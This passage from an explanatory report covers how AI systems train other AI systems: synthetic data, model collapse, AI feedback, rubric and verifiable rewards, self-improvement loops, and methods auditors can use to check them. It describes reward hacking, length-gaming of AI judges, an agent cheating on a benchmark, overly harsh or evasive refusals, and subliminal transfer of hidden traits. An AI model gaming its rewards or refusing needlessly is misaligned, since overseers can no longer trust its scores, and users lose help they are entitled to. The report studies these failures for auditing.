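The main cause is sampling. Suppose a corpus of a million words contains the word "quoin" (a stone at the corner of a building) once. Even a perfect model that writes a new million-word corpus has a 37% chance of leaving the word out. If it does, the word is missing from the next model's training data, and that model will never write it. Over many generations the rare words disappear first, then the fairly rare ones, until the output may have hardly any variety. Limits on what a network can represent and flaws in the training method can add to the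 problem. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that, for simple word distributions, the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original corpus.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles. For each 64-token passage, the model then wrote the next 64 tokens, which gave an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process, running each experiment five times. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The first fine-tuning cut it from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original text, they put the loss in performance at "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Some later outputs were very strange.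 Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model produced a phrase about translation into more than 100 languages.

The result is real but applies more narrowly than its reputation suggests. The later models had still learned part of the task. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. The experiment did not filter out bad text, whereas every project described above filtered its output, chose its prompts carefully or included real text.

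In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (April 2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that earlier studies had mostly made the unrealistic assumption that each generation's data replaces what came before. On the internet, new text mostly accumulates alongside the old. They trained successive small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. The test error rose with each generation when synthetic stories replaced the previous set, but stayed level or fell when synthetic stories were added to everything collected so far. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment tests whether keeping the starting data protects a model, but provides little evidence about whether people have to write that data.

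They also proved the point for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to data, where it is possible to calculate the expected error exactly. After *n* rounds:

- Error if data are replaced = *c* × *n*
- Error if data accumulate = *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

Here *c* is a constant that depends on the noise in the data, the number of input variables and the number of examples added per round. After ten rounds the error is 10*c* in the first case and about 1.55*c* in the second, where it never exceeds about 1.64*c* however many rounds follow. The error grows more slowly in the second case because the tenth batch, for example, is only a tenth of the accumulated data, so its noise has little effect on the fit.

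Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether accumulation helps only because later models get more data. They gave some models equally large datasets that were entirely synthetic, and performance still got worse, although more slowly. Accumulation did not fully prevent the decline in one type of image generator. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the faces it generated.

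Later work has mostly refined these findings. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes keeping some of the human data as a simple remedy, but points out that models now also learn unintentionally from one another's text, which the earlier experiments did not cover. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues that degradation is inevitable when a model trains on its own output, but it defines forgetting as any change in the model's predictions. The conclusion follows from that definition and does not show that the damage would be large. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* is more hopeful, finding that successive learners can settle on a stable, well-structured dataset, though it studies a much simpler kind of network.

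Some writers still think even a very small share of synthetic text is dangerous, as *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* argues. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which data accumulated, or with the amount of synthetic text in recent models' training data. But those models are only a few generations removed from human text, and a longer chain could still slowly lose rare material. It therefore matters for an audit how many generations of models separate the training text from its human sources, and whether the developers kept those sources in the training data.

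### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Synthetic text may also carry traits that nobody can detect by reading it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seems unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes one example, in which the researchers prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes named cats, and it could even open a reply with "Purrfect!"

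Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Other researchers found it in a small Gemma model from Google. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers carry a pattern specific to one model's weights, which a differently built model can't pick up, rather than a hidden message that any reader could decode.

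The cause is in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If that is right, full fine-tuning may not carry the same risk. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which also means outsiders cannot easily test the explanation on the GPT models. In the meantime, an auditor should record which model wrote the data, what prompt it was given and whether it shares a base model with the student. A developer who distils a model into its own successor creates the conditions in which the effect occurs, and removing every mention of the trait from the data would not prevent it.

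### Synthetic data in 2025 and 2026

Rewriting web text was a research idea in January 2024 and common practice by 2026. *It's All Training* lists releases from MiniMax, Kimi and NVIDIA among the many that use it. Developers also reuse synthetic text that others have made. The pre-training mix in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) includes six sets of synthetic code data from NVIDIA, with material such as code reviews, questions and answers, and translations between programming languages. The sets hold about 588 billion tokens in total. The model trained on each set twice, so they supplied about 1.18 trillion training tokens, or 5% of the mix. Another 4% came from mathematics examples formatted like supervised fine-tuning data, which developers in early 2024 would more often have saved for post-training.

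This makes it harder to say who wrote the data. The German and English model's developers chose the datasets and how often to use them, but NVIDIA had chosen the teacher models, prompts and filters. An auditor has to trace the data back to NVIDIA to find out what those were.

Model-written text also has more modest uses. A model tends to lose some of its old skills when developers train it on new material, and they can mix in model-written examples to protect those skills. In small-scale trials for the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), new training lowered a model's instruction-following score from 88.7% to 86.1%, and adding such examples raised it to 88.2%. Its mathematics score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% and did not recover. The developers changed other settings between trials, so they do not treat the figures as a controlled test. For the final, much larger model, they also added some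 of the base model's original training data.

SYNTH, the corpus presented in *It's All Training*, goes much further. The company PleIAs and its academic partners started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and produced almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages. They first fine-tuned two helper models on examples from a frontier model. One wrote questions about each passage, and the other wrote answers with the reasoning spelled out. To keep the questions varied, software randomly chose each one's type, difficulty, imagined user and three other features, using probabilities that people had set. In a fifth of cases, the right response was to refuse, correct the question or express doubt, so that the models would not learn that every question has a confident answer.

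The team trained its models on this corpus alone, with no separate post-training. To test the effect of the data, it also trained two otherwise identical 600-million-weight models, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. Even after those two received post-training, the SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones. It did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge, as one might expect from a limited set of articles. All the models were small by 2026 standards.

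SYNTH comes close to a corpus written entirely by AI, but people shaped it at every stage. Wikipedia's volunteers wrote the articles it drew on, most of which came from a list of about 50,000 "vital" topics that volunteers had also drawn up. When early tests showed gaps in law, medicine and chemistry, the team added articles on those subjects. Models trained on SYNTH needed far fewer training tokens than their rivals, by a factor of 10 to 140 in one part of the paper and 80 to 700 in another, but this comparison leaves out the text used to train the frontier model and the helpers' base models.

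## Checking who judged the answers

In early 2024, the best evidence that AI trains AI came from the stage where someone or something judges the model's answers. Anthropic had published a method in which a model supplied more than half of the preference labels, and Google researchers had found AI labels at least as useful as human ones on three tasks. But people still made the preference comparisons for Llama 3. An auditor has to find out who or what judged each answer, and who decided what counted as a good one.

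### From preferences to a reward

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and a standard formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = sigmoid(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

Suppose the reward model gives the clear answer to the pencil question a score of 1.2 and the muddled one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the clear answer 73% of the time. A difference of 0 would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%.

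Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. If three in four annotators pick the clear answer, the best-fitting difference between the two answers' scores is about 1.1. When the language model later trains on these scores, developers usually subtract a penalty if it moves far from its starting point. The reward model only approximates people's taste, so without the penalty the language model may start to produce text that scores well but reads badly, which researchers call reward hacking.

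RLAIF changes one step in this procedure by having a model, instead of a person, choose between the two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI does. If the AI judge puts 60% on answer *a*, the reward model learns to score *a* about 0.4 higher than the other answer, and the later steps stay the same. The outcome therefore depends on how closely the AI's choices match people's and how training handles the mismatches.

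### Constitutional AI

In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without using any human labels for harm. They started with a model trained solely to be helpful, using human feedback. That model recommended an app when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

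The researchers then told the model to criticise its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it. The new answer advised against the hacking because it would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They repeated the criticism and rewriting four times for each prompt, each time using one of 16 principles chosen at random. They then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.

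The next stage used AI labels. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate model, acting as judge, read both along with a principle and chose A or B. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Software recorded the probability the judge gave each letter. The reward model learned harmlessness from these labels and helpfulness from human labels.

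People still did a good deal of the work:

- **Principles.** The researchers wrote 16 for each stage and admit that they chose them in an ad hoc way.
- **Helpfulness labels.** People made 135,296 comparisons and the AI judge made 182,831, so people supplied 43% of the preference labels.
- **Prompts.** People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts used in the first stage and all 135,296 of the helpfulness prompts. The reinforcement learning stage added 965,442 prompts written by a model, which brought the human share down to 14%.
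- **Evaluation.** Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons between the finished models.

The crowdworkers judged the new model to be less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it lost little helpfulness. This does not show that the AI was the better judge, because the model trained on human labels had learned one standard and was tested on another. Anthropic's annotators had tended to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that" when they labelled the training data, but for the final tests the company told crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the question. The result is better evidence that a model can apply a written standard, and that developers can change the standard without collecting new labels for harm.

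The method also had a weakness that recurs throughout later work on AI judges. With too much training, the model became overly harsh or ended its replies to most hostile prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage this. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its labels were close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, which made the trained model's answers less extreme.

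### AI labels against human labels

Constitutional AI mixed the two kinds of feedback, so it didn't show how they compare. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared them at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2024. They used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. For each task they trained one model on human labels and one on labels from PaLM 2 Large, then the largest of Google's PaLM 2 models. The models they trained were much smaller.

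Human raters then judged about 2,000 sets of answers, with three raters for each set. The baseline had only supervised fine-tuning.

| Result | As rated | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels beat the baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels beat the baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful replies: AI labels beat the baseline | 63% | 61% |
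| Helpful replies: human labels beat the baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful replies: AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless replies: AI labels | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless replies: human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless replies: baseline | 64% | 64% |

On the first two tasks there was no significant difference between AI and human labels, and on harmlessness the AI labels did better. Both kinds of feedback taught the model to write longer summaries, about 160 characters, up from 132, and raters tend to prefer longer ones. Adjusting for length makes the gain on summaries from either kind look smaller, but it hardly changes the comparison between AI and human labels, which was the point of the experiment.

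Lee and colleagues estimated that labeling a pair of summaries cost $0.06 with AI, at GPT-4's prices, and $0.67 with a human, at the rates of Google's annotation service. At those prices, labeling all 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $5,500 with AI and about $62,000 with humans. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI judge.

They also tried a variant with no reward model. During training, an AI judge rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A reward model learns from answers written before training starts, so it becomes less reliable as the language model changes. Direct scoring avoids this, but the judge has to run throughout training. With a judge the same size as the model being trained, raters preferred the direct version's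 summaries to those from the usual method 60% of the time. For helpful replies, the judge and the starting model were identical, and the trained model still beat the baseline 66% of the time. That result came from a single round of training, so it doesn't show whether the gains would continue over several rounds.

People set the standard for the AI judge here too. The researchers' instructions for judging summaries defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The researchers tried several prompts for each task and used the one whose labels best matched existing human labels. So even the models trained on AI labels depended to some extent on human labels.

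### Labels or answers?

A strong model can help a weaker one by choosing between the weaker model's answers or by writing good answers for it to imitate. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) compared the two methods. The researchers had noticed that open-source developers often fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then used GPT-4 to label preferences. When the model improved, the gain was attributed to the preference labels, but the developers had also switched to a stronger model for help.

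To separate these effects, they trained several open models in three ways on the same set of users' prompts:

- The model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- The model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's preference labels on the other 90%.
- The model imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

Each model's score was how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of text-davinci-003, the older OpenAI model whose outputs were used to train Alpaca. For most base models, training on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's labels raised this win rate by more than 10 percentage points over training on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But training on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every base model, and adding GPT-4's labels after that raised the win rate little or not at all. The pattern was the same with Anthropic's Claude as both teacher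 and judge.

Sharma and colleagues use a simulation to illustrate a possible explanation. In it, 100 possible answers are ranked from worst to best. The teacher usually gives answers around the 80th place and the student around the 40th. A judge can only choose among the answers it sees, so it can't reward a very good answer if the student never writes one. The judge's labels help the student improve, but copying the teacher helps it more. Labels become more valuable once the student sometimes writes better answers than the teacher, because they can reinforce the best of these, while imitation would hold the student back.

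This does not contradict the Google result, because Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human labels, whereas Sharma and colleagues compared AI labels with AI answers. In Google's experiments, labels from a judge the same size as the model in training still led to summaries that beat the baseline, so AI labels can help without a stronger judge. One limitation of the NeurIPS study is that the same AI model supplied the labels and did the final scoring. Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their finding to human feedback, because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

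An audit should record which model wrote the examples and which judged the answers. If the judge was much stronger than the model being trained, the improvement may really be distillation, and it provides little evidence about whether AI can train a model to surpass its teachers.

### When GPT-4 wrote the reward

AI can also write the rules for judging the answers. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots, which researchers normally do by trial and error. A reward function is a short program that gives a robot points as it practises. For example, a reward function for teaching a robot hand to turn a cube might add points when the cube gets closer to the target position and subtract points when the cube spins too fast.

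The team, from NVIDIA and three American universities, gave GPT-4 the simulator's code and a one-line description of the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions, and software trained a robot controller with each one and measured how well the controller did the task. GPT-4 then received the best candidate, with a record of how each part of its reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each run had five such rounds, and the team did five runs per task. Without the detailed record, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

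The team tested the system on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, against rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. *Eureka* claims that GPT-4's rewards outperformed the human ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, GPT-4's rewards matched or beat the human ones on 24 tasks, which is 83% of 29, so the headline figure appears to include ties. The result is still strong, especially as the other training settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards. The system also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen, after the team had split the problem into two stages.

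GPT-4 wrote the rewards used in training, but people had defined what counted as success. The task descriptions and the final performance measure came from existing benchmarks, and the software kept whichever reward produced the best result on that measure. The measure could miss things people cared about. In another test, people described how a simulated humanoid's running should improve, and GPT-4 revised the reward to match. The resulting humanoid ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of 20 users preferred it to the one trained for the benchmark score.

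### Verifiable rewards since 2025

Training with verifiable rewards needs no judge. The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a base model to reason without showing it any examples of human reasoning.

For each question, the experimental model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers. Software gave rewards for correct results in mathematics, for programs that passed their tests, and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. The software then compared each answer with the others in its group:

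Advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and we ignore the format reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and give no basis for preferring one answer to another.

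Software graded about 5.3 million answers this way over 10,400 training steps. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model for reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit one during long training. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing power.

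No person or AI model judged those millions of answers, but someone had to choose the questions and supply the correct results and tests. A fixed check also measures only what it was designed to measure. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, but this did not lower its reward as long as the answer was right. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the output easier to read.

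R1 also learned from AI judgments, although it is now famous for verifiable rewards. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, compared pairs of answers, and DeepSeek used 66,000 of these pairs to train a reward model. DeepSeek had each pair judged four times with the order of the answers shuffled, kept only clear preferences, and made sure that the winning answers were not longer overall than the losing ones. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

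### Written rubrics

For the many tasks that have no known answer to check against, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt, and have an AI judge decide whether an answer meets each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way of turning these decisions into a reward. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes a fault. Software adds up the weights of the good criteria an answer meets and the faults it avoids, then divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs throughout.

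Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for advising an urgent visit to a doctor, 3 for explaining why, and −2 for suggesting a specific dose of a drug. An answer that gives the urgent advice with no explanation and no dose gets 5 points for the advice and 2 for avoiding the penalty, out of a possible 10, so it scores 0.7. A developer can see where it lost points, which a single overall mark would not show.

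In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI compared rubric grading with asking a judge for one overall score. They trained models on medical and scientific questions, and the best rubric version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of health advice, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Rubrics can also supplement a fixed check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports work in which rubrics penalised faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would have accepted.

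Whoever writes the rubric sets the standard, whether that is a person or a model. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on 402 prompts, for which experts curated the criteria, about 7.4 per prompt or 3,000 in all. The AI judge cost about $12 for the whole run. On 81 prompts kept out of training, the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30, and the answers became a third shorter.

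Other developers have a model write the rubric as well. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, Lambert reproduces instructions for a model to write 7 to 20 criteria for a science question, using a reference answer as a guide. AI then writes and applies the detailed standard, while people supply the instructions and perhaps the reference answer. The term "rubric rewards" covers rubrics written by people and by models, so an auditor can't tell from the term alone who wrote the rubric for a run.

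*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that models trained with the same rubric but different judges behaved differently. A written rubric leaves room for interpretation, and the trained model picks up the judge's interpretation.

The same question about authorship applies to training environments. An environment combines a task, the tools for working on it and a check on the result. K2-Horizon's specialist versions, for example, practised with search engines and simulated users. A model can write any of these parts. In *Eureka*, GPT-4 wrote the reward, and people supplied the simulator and the measure of success. Lambert describes a more recent case in which the company Cursor had a model check its own programming attempts against a list of common bugs and insert a hint where it found one. The model then learned from the hints as well as from whether the code worked.

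If a model writes both the tasks and the tests, the check is still automatic, but "verifiable" no longer means that a person decided what was correct. A faulty test will reward faulty programs every time. The auditor should ask who checked the tests and how many of them a person read.

### What people still do

The price of human judgement gives some idea of how far AI has replaced it. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs $1 or more, and sometimes over $10, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. That makes the human label at least 100 times as expensive, compared with about 11 times in Lee and colleagues' 2023 estimate. Both estimates show how much money a laboratory could save by doing without human labels, but they cover different tasks, so they don't show that human labels have become more expensive.

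According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although academic studies often find that AI labels work about as well. NVIDIA continues to combine human preferences bought from Scale AI with feedback from models. Companies that pay a hundred times more for human labels probably see some difference between the two. But prices don't show how many labels they buy, and Lambert notes that nobody has studied whether human data gives developers finer control over a finished product.

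The remaining human work is mostly where models are least reliable. Models now write most example answers better than people could at scale, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. People are still needed to create benchmarks and establish correct answers, and some researchers send them only the difficult comparisons and leave the rest to AI. The 3,000 rubric criteria in *Autorubric* took expert knowledge to prepare, but the AI judge could then apply them to any number of answers for a few dollars. Counting labels would understate the human contribution, because one expert's criterion may be used to decide thousands of them.

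### How AI judging fails

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as the number of labels grows, but bias doesn't, and training can amplify it.

Suppose two judges each agree with people on 78% of pairs of answers, but one makes its mistakes at random and the other makes them whenever the worse answer is longer. A model trained by the second judge will learn to write longer answers, and its scores will rise even if the answers get no better.

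Several biases of this kind are well documented. Lee and colleagues showed their judges the same two summaries in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest in 56%. They averaged the results from the two orders, which removes much of this position bias. Models also tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. This is harder to correct, and is a particular worry when a model judges its own successor. A panel of different judges can help. *Judging the Judges* cites earlier research in which a group of smaller models gave better evaluations than one large model and showed less bias towards any one model's answers. But models that learned from similar data may miss the same errors.

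Training pushes a model toward whatever the judge rewards, so it can expose weaknesses that a test of the judge on ordinary answers would miss. The stock phrases from Constitutional AI are an example. A high reward at the end of training therefore proves little, as does a high benchmark score that an agent earned by cheating. It would be reassuring if a different AI judge agreed, but the test needs care. *Autorubric* tried a second judge but also generated new answers, and called the result inconclusive because either change could have affected the scores.

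The most direct test is to compare the judge's choices with fresh human labels. People choose between answers from the finished model, on prompts that played no part in training or in designing the judge. They aren't told which model wrote each answer or what the judge decided. The auditor then calculates how often the judge agrees with these people, and how often they agree with each other. It helps to calculate agreement separately for pairs where one answer is much longer, or where the judge's own model wrote one of them, since an overall average can hide a consistent mistake.

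A judge's agreement with people should be compared with people's agreement with each other on the same kind of examples. Lee and colleagues report that their best judge matched human choices on 78% of summary pairs, while people agreed with each other on 73% to 77%. But they measured the judge only on pairs where the human annotator had a strong preference, which are presumably easier, and the human figure was an estimate for the whole dataset. The judge also matched human choices less often on the other tasks, at 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

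Agreement on labels also doesn't guarantee a better model. When Lee and colleagues improved the judge's prompt, its agreement with people rose from 76.1% to 78.0%, and raters preferred the resulting summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. Yet the reward model trained on the better labels predicted human choices less accurately (74.2%) than the one trained on the worse labels (77.9%). Anyone who compared only the reward models would have picked the wrong one, so people need to judge the finished model's answers as well as the labels that trained it.

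## Checking whether the gains continue round after round

Google's experiments with AI labels improved a model in a single round of training, which isn't enough to show a loop. To check for one, an auditor needs test scores after every round and a record of whether the weights, the training data or the judge carried over to the next. The auditor should also note any help from people or other models, since it could explain gains that look like self-improvement.

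How fast the gains shrink also matters. If each round adds half as much as the one before, all the later rounds together will add no more than the first.

### A model that scores its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University ran the best-known loop of early 2024, described in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on examples of good answers and of good judging. This first model wrote four answers to each new request and scored them from 0 to 5. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and dropped pairs with equal scores. They trained the model on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely without a separate reward model. The second model wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

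The first model produced 3,964 pairs for training the second, and the second produced 6,942 for training the third, so there were only two rounds of self-training.

| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning, scored out of 10 by GPT-4 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
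| School mathematics problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Average length of an answer | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rate rose by 5.4 points in the first round and 5.1 in the second, so the gain barely shrank. But the second round used 75% more pairs. The answers also more than doubled in length over the two rounds, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the comparison. In a small blind test, the researchers themselves preferred the third model to one trained only on the human-written answers in 66% of cases, and had the opposite preference in 18%. That is evidence of a real improvement, although longer answers can sway people too.

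The model also became a better judge of its own answers, as a loop of this kind requires, but only slightly. Its agreement with human rankings rose by three points over the two rounds, whereas the judging examples used at the start had raised it by almost 14, from 65.1% to 78.7%.

The gains were also uneven across subjects. Yuan and colleagues found no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning on the requests used for the win rates. Another test showed a small gain in that area, but the model solved a smaller share of school mathematics problems. The researchers conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

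"Self-rewarding" describes the scoring, but the loop also depended on several things from outside:

- 3,200 human-written examples of good answers, from a public dataset called Open Assistant.
- 1,630 judging examples. A model wrote them, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had.
- New requests, which a fixed copy of Llama 2-Chat wrote by imitating earlier ones. A further experiment showed that the model in training could write them too.
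- The choice of checkpoint. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared successive copies of the model on 253 requests to decide when training should stop.
- The scoring rubric and the training settings, which people chose. The rubric made a large difference: with another five-point scale, the starting model's agreement with human rankings was 26.6% instead of 65.1%.

The researchers expected the effect to level off in realistic settings. They tested only one starting model and called their results preliminary, so the experiment shows that a second round can help but not how many further rounds would.

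### Two loops that levelled off

Another loop from January 2024 did run until the gains had nearly stopped. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, call their method SPIN. It has no judge. A fine-tuned model writes new answers to prompts from the dataset it was fine-tuned on, and the training always treats the dataset's answer as better than the model's own:

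Score of an answer = *λ* × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the old model)

Loss = log(1 + e^(−(score of the dataset's answer − score of the old model's answer)))

Training reduces the loss by making the dataset's answers more likely and the old model's answers less likely. The setting *λ* controls how far the model moves in one round. The new model then writes the next batch of answers, and the procedure repeats. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that the process stops once the model's answers are indistinguishable from those in the dataset, because there is then nothing left to learn.

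Four rounds of training on a model with seven billion weights, using 50,000 prompts, raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two only 1.04 between them. If the gains had halved exactly each round, the total after four rounds would have been 4.99 points, close to the actual 5.02, and all further rounds together could have added only about a third of a point. Training for longer within the first round did not match the result of the second, so repeating the process did help.

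The researchers attribute the limit to the fixed target data, which they describe as human. But they selected that data from UltraChat, a collection of about 1.4 million dialogues that its makers had produced with OpenAI's models. SPIN was therefore closer to distillation in several steps, and the quality of OpenAI's models limited how far it could go.

Google DeepMind had tried a loop with a more reliable check a month earlier. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, had PaLM 2 models write 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. Software kept the solutions that reached the known answer or passed the tests, up to ten per problem. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these, used the improved model to write new solutions, and repeated the process.

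In mathematics, the larger model's test score rose by about six points in total, mostly in the first round. It reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached only 40.3%, so the later rounds helped more than extra data from the original model did. In programming, the second round lowered the test score, while the score on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model had fit too closely to a small set of problems.

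This loop needed people to collect the problems and supply the answers or tests, but not to write the solutions for training. With one solution for each of about 5,000 questions, training on the model's own solutions gave a higher score than training on human-written ones.

They also restarted from the original model's weights in every round, because training the improved model further made it worse at other programming tasks. Only the solutions carried progress from one round to the next. Restarting the weights therefore doesn't rule out a loop, and an auditor should check whether the improved model contributed to the next round, as it did here.

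### Learning from a weaker teacher

In these loops, a model learns from its own output or from answers chosen with outside help. If AI systems are to train their successors, a weaker model will also have to teach a stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a weak model in place of people to study whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves.

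They first trained a small model on correct labels for a task. This teacher then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and a much stronger pupil trained on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is:

Performance gap recovered = (pupil's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the pupil 72% and the ceiling is 84%, the pupil has recovered 12 of the 24 points, which gives a value of 0.5. A value of 0 means the pupil is no better than its teacher, and a value of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

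The pupils nearly always outperformed their teachers. On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Encouraging the pupil during training to trust its own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. But pupils usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer. This is discouraging for loops that rely on AI judges, because a reward model has to learn that same task.

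The researchers also tried a chain, in which a small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still. The extra steps did not reliably help. They improved results on chess puzzles, where a small model had taught a much larger one badly, but helped only a little with the language tasks and not at all with preferences.

The strong model's advantage came from its pre-training. Burns and colleagues explain that the weak teacher doesn't need to supply new abilities, only to draw out what the strong model already knows. As with NVIDIA's model and its teacher, an older model can help post-train a stronger successor, but something else has to make the successor stronger.

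The stronger model can also learn the weaker model's mistakes. When the difference in ability was large, the stronger model's performance often rose at first and then fell as training continued. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), similarly concludes that the weaker model must be reasonably good and that the stronger model should not train on its labels for too long.

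### Can a model learn more than its data contained?

In 2024 the computer scientist Stefano Soatto raised a more basic objection, that models cannot create information beyond their training data. There is a theorem behind this idea. If a model has access only to its training data and random numbers, then

I(world; model's output) ≤ I(world; training data)

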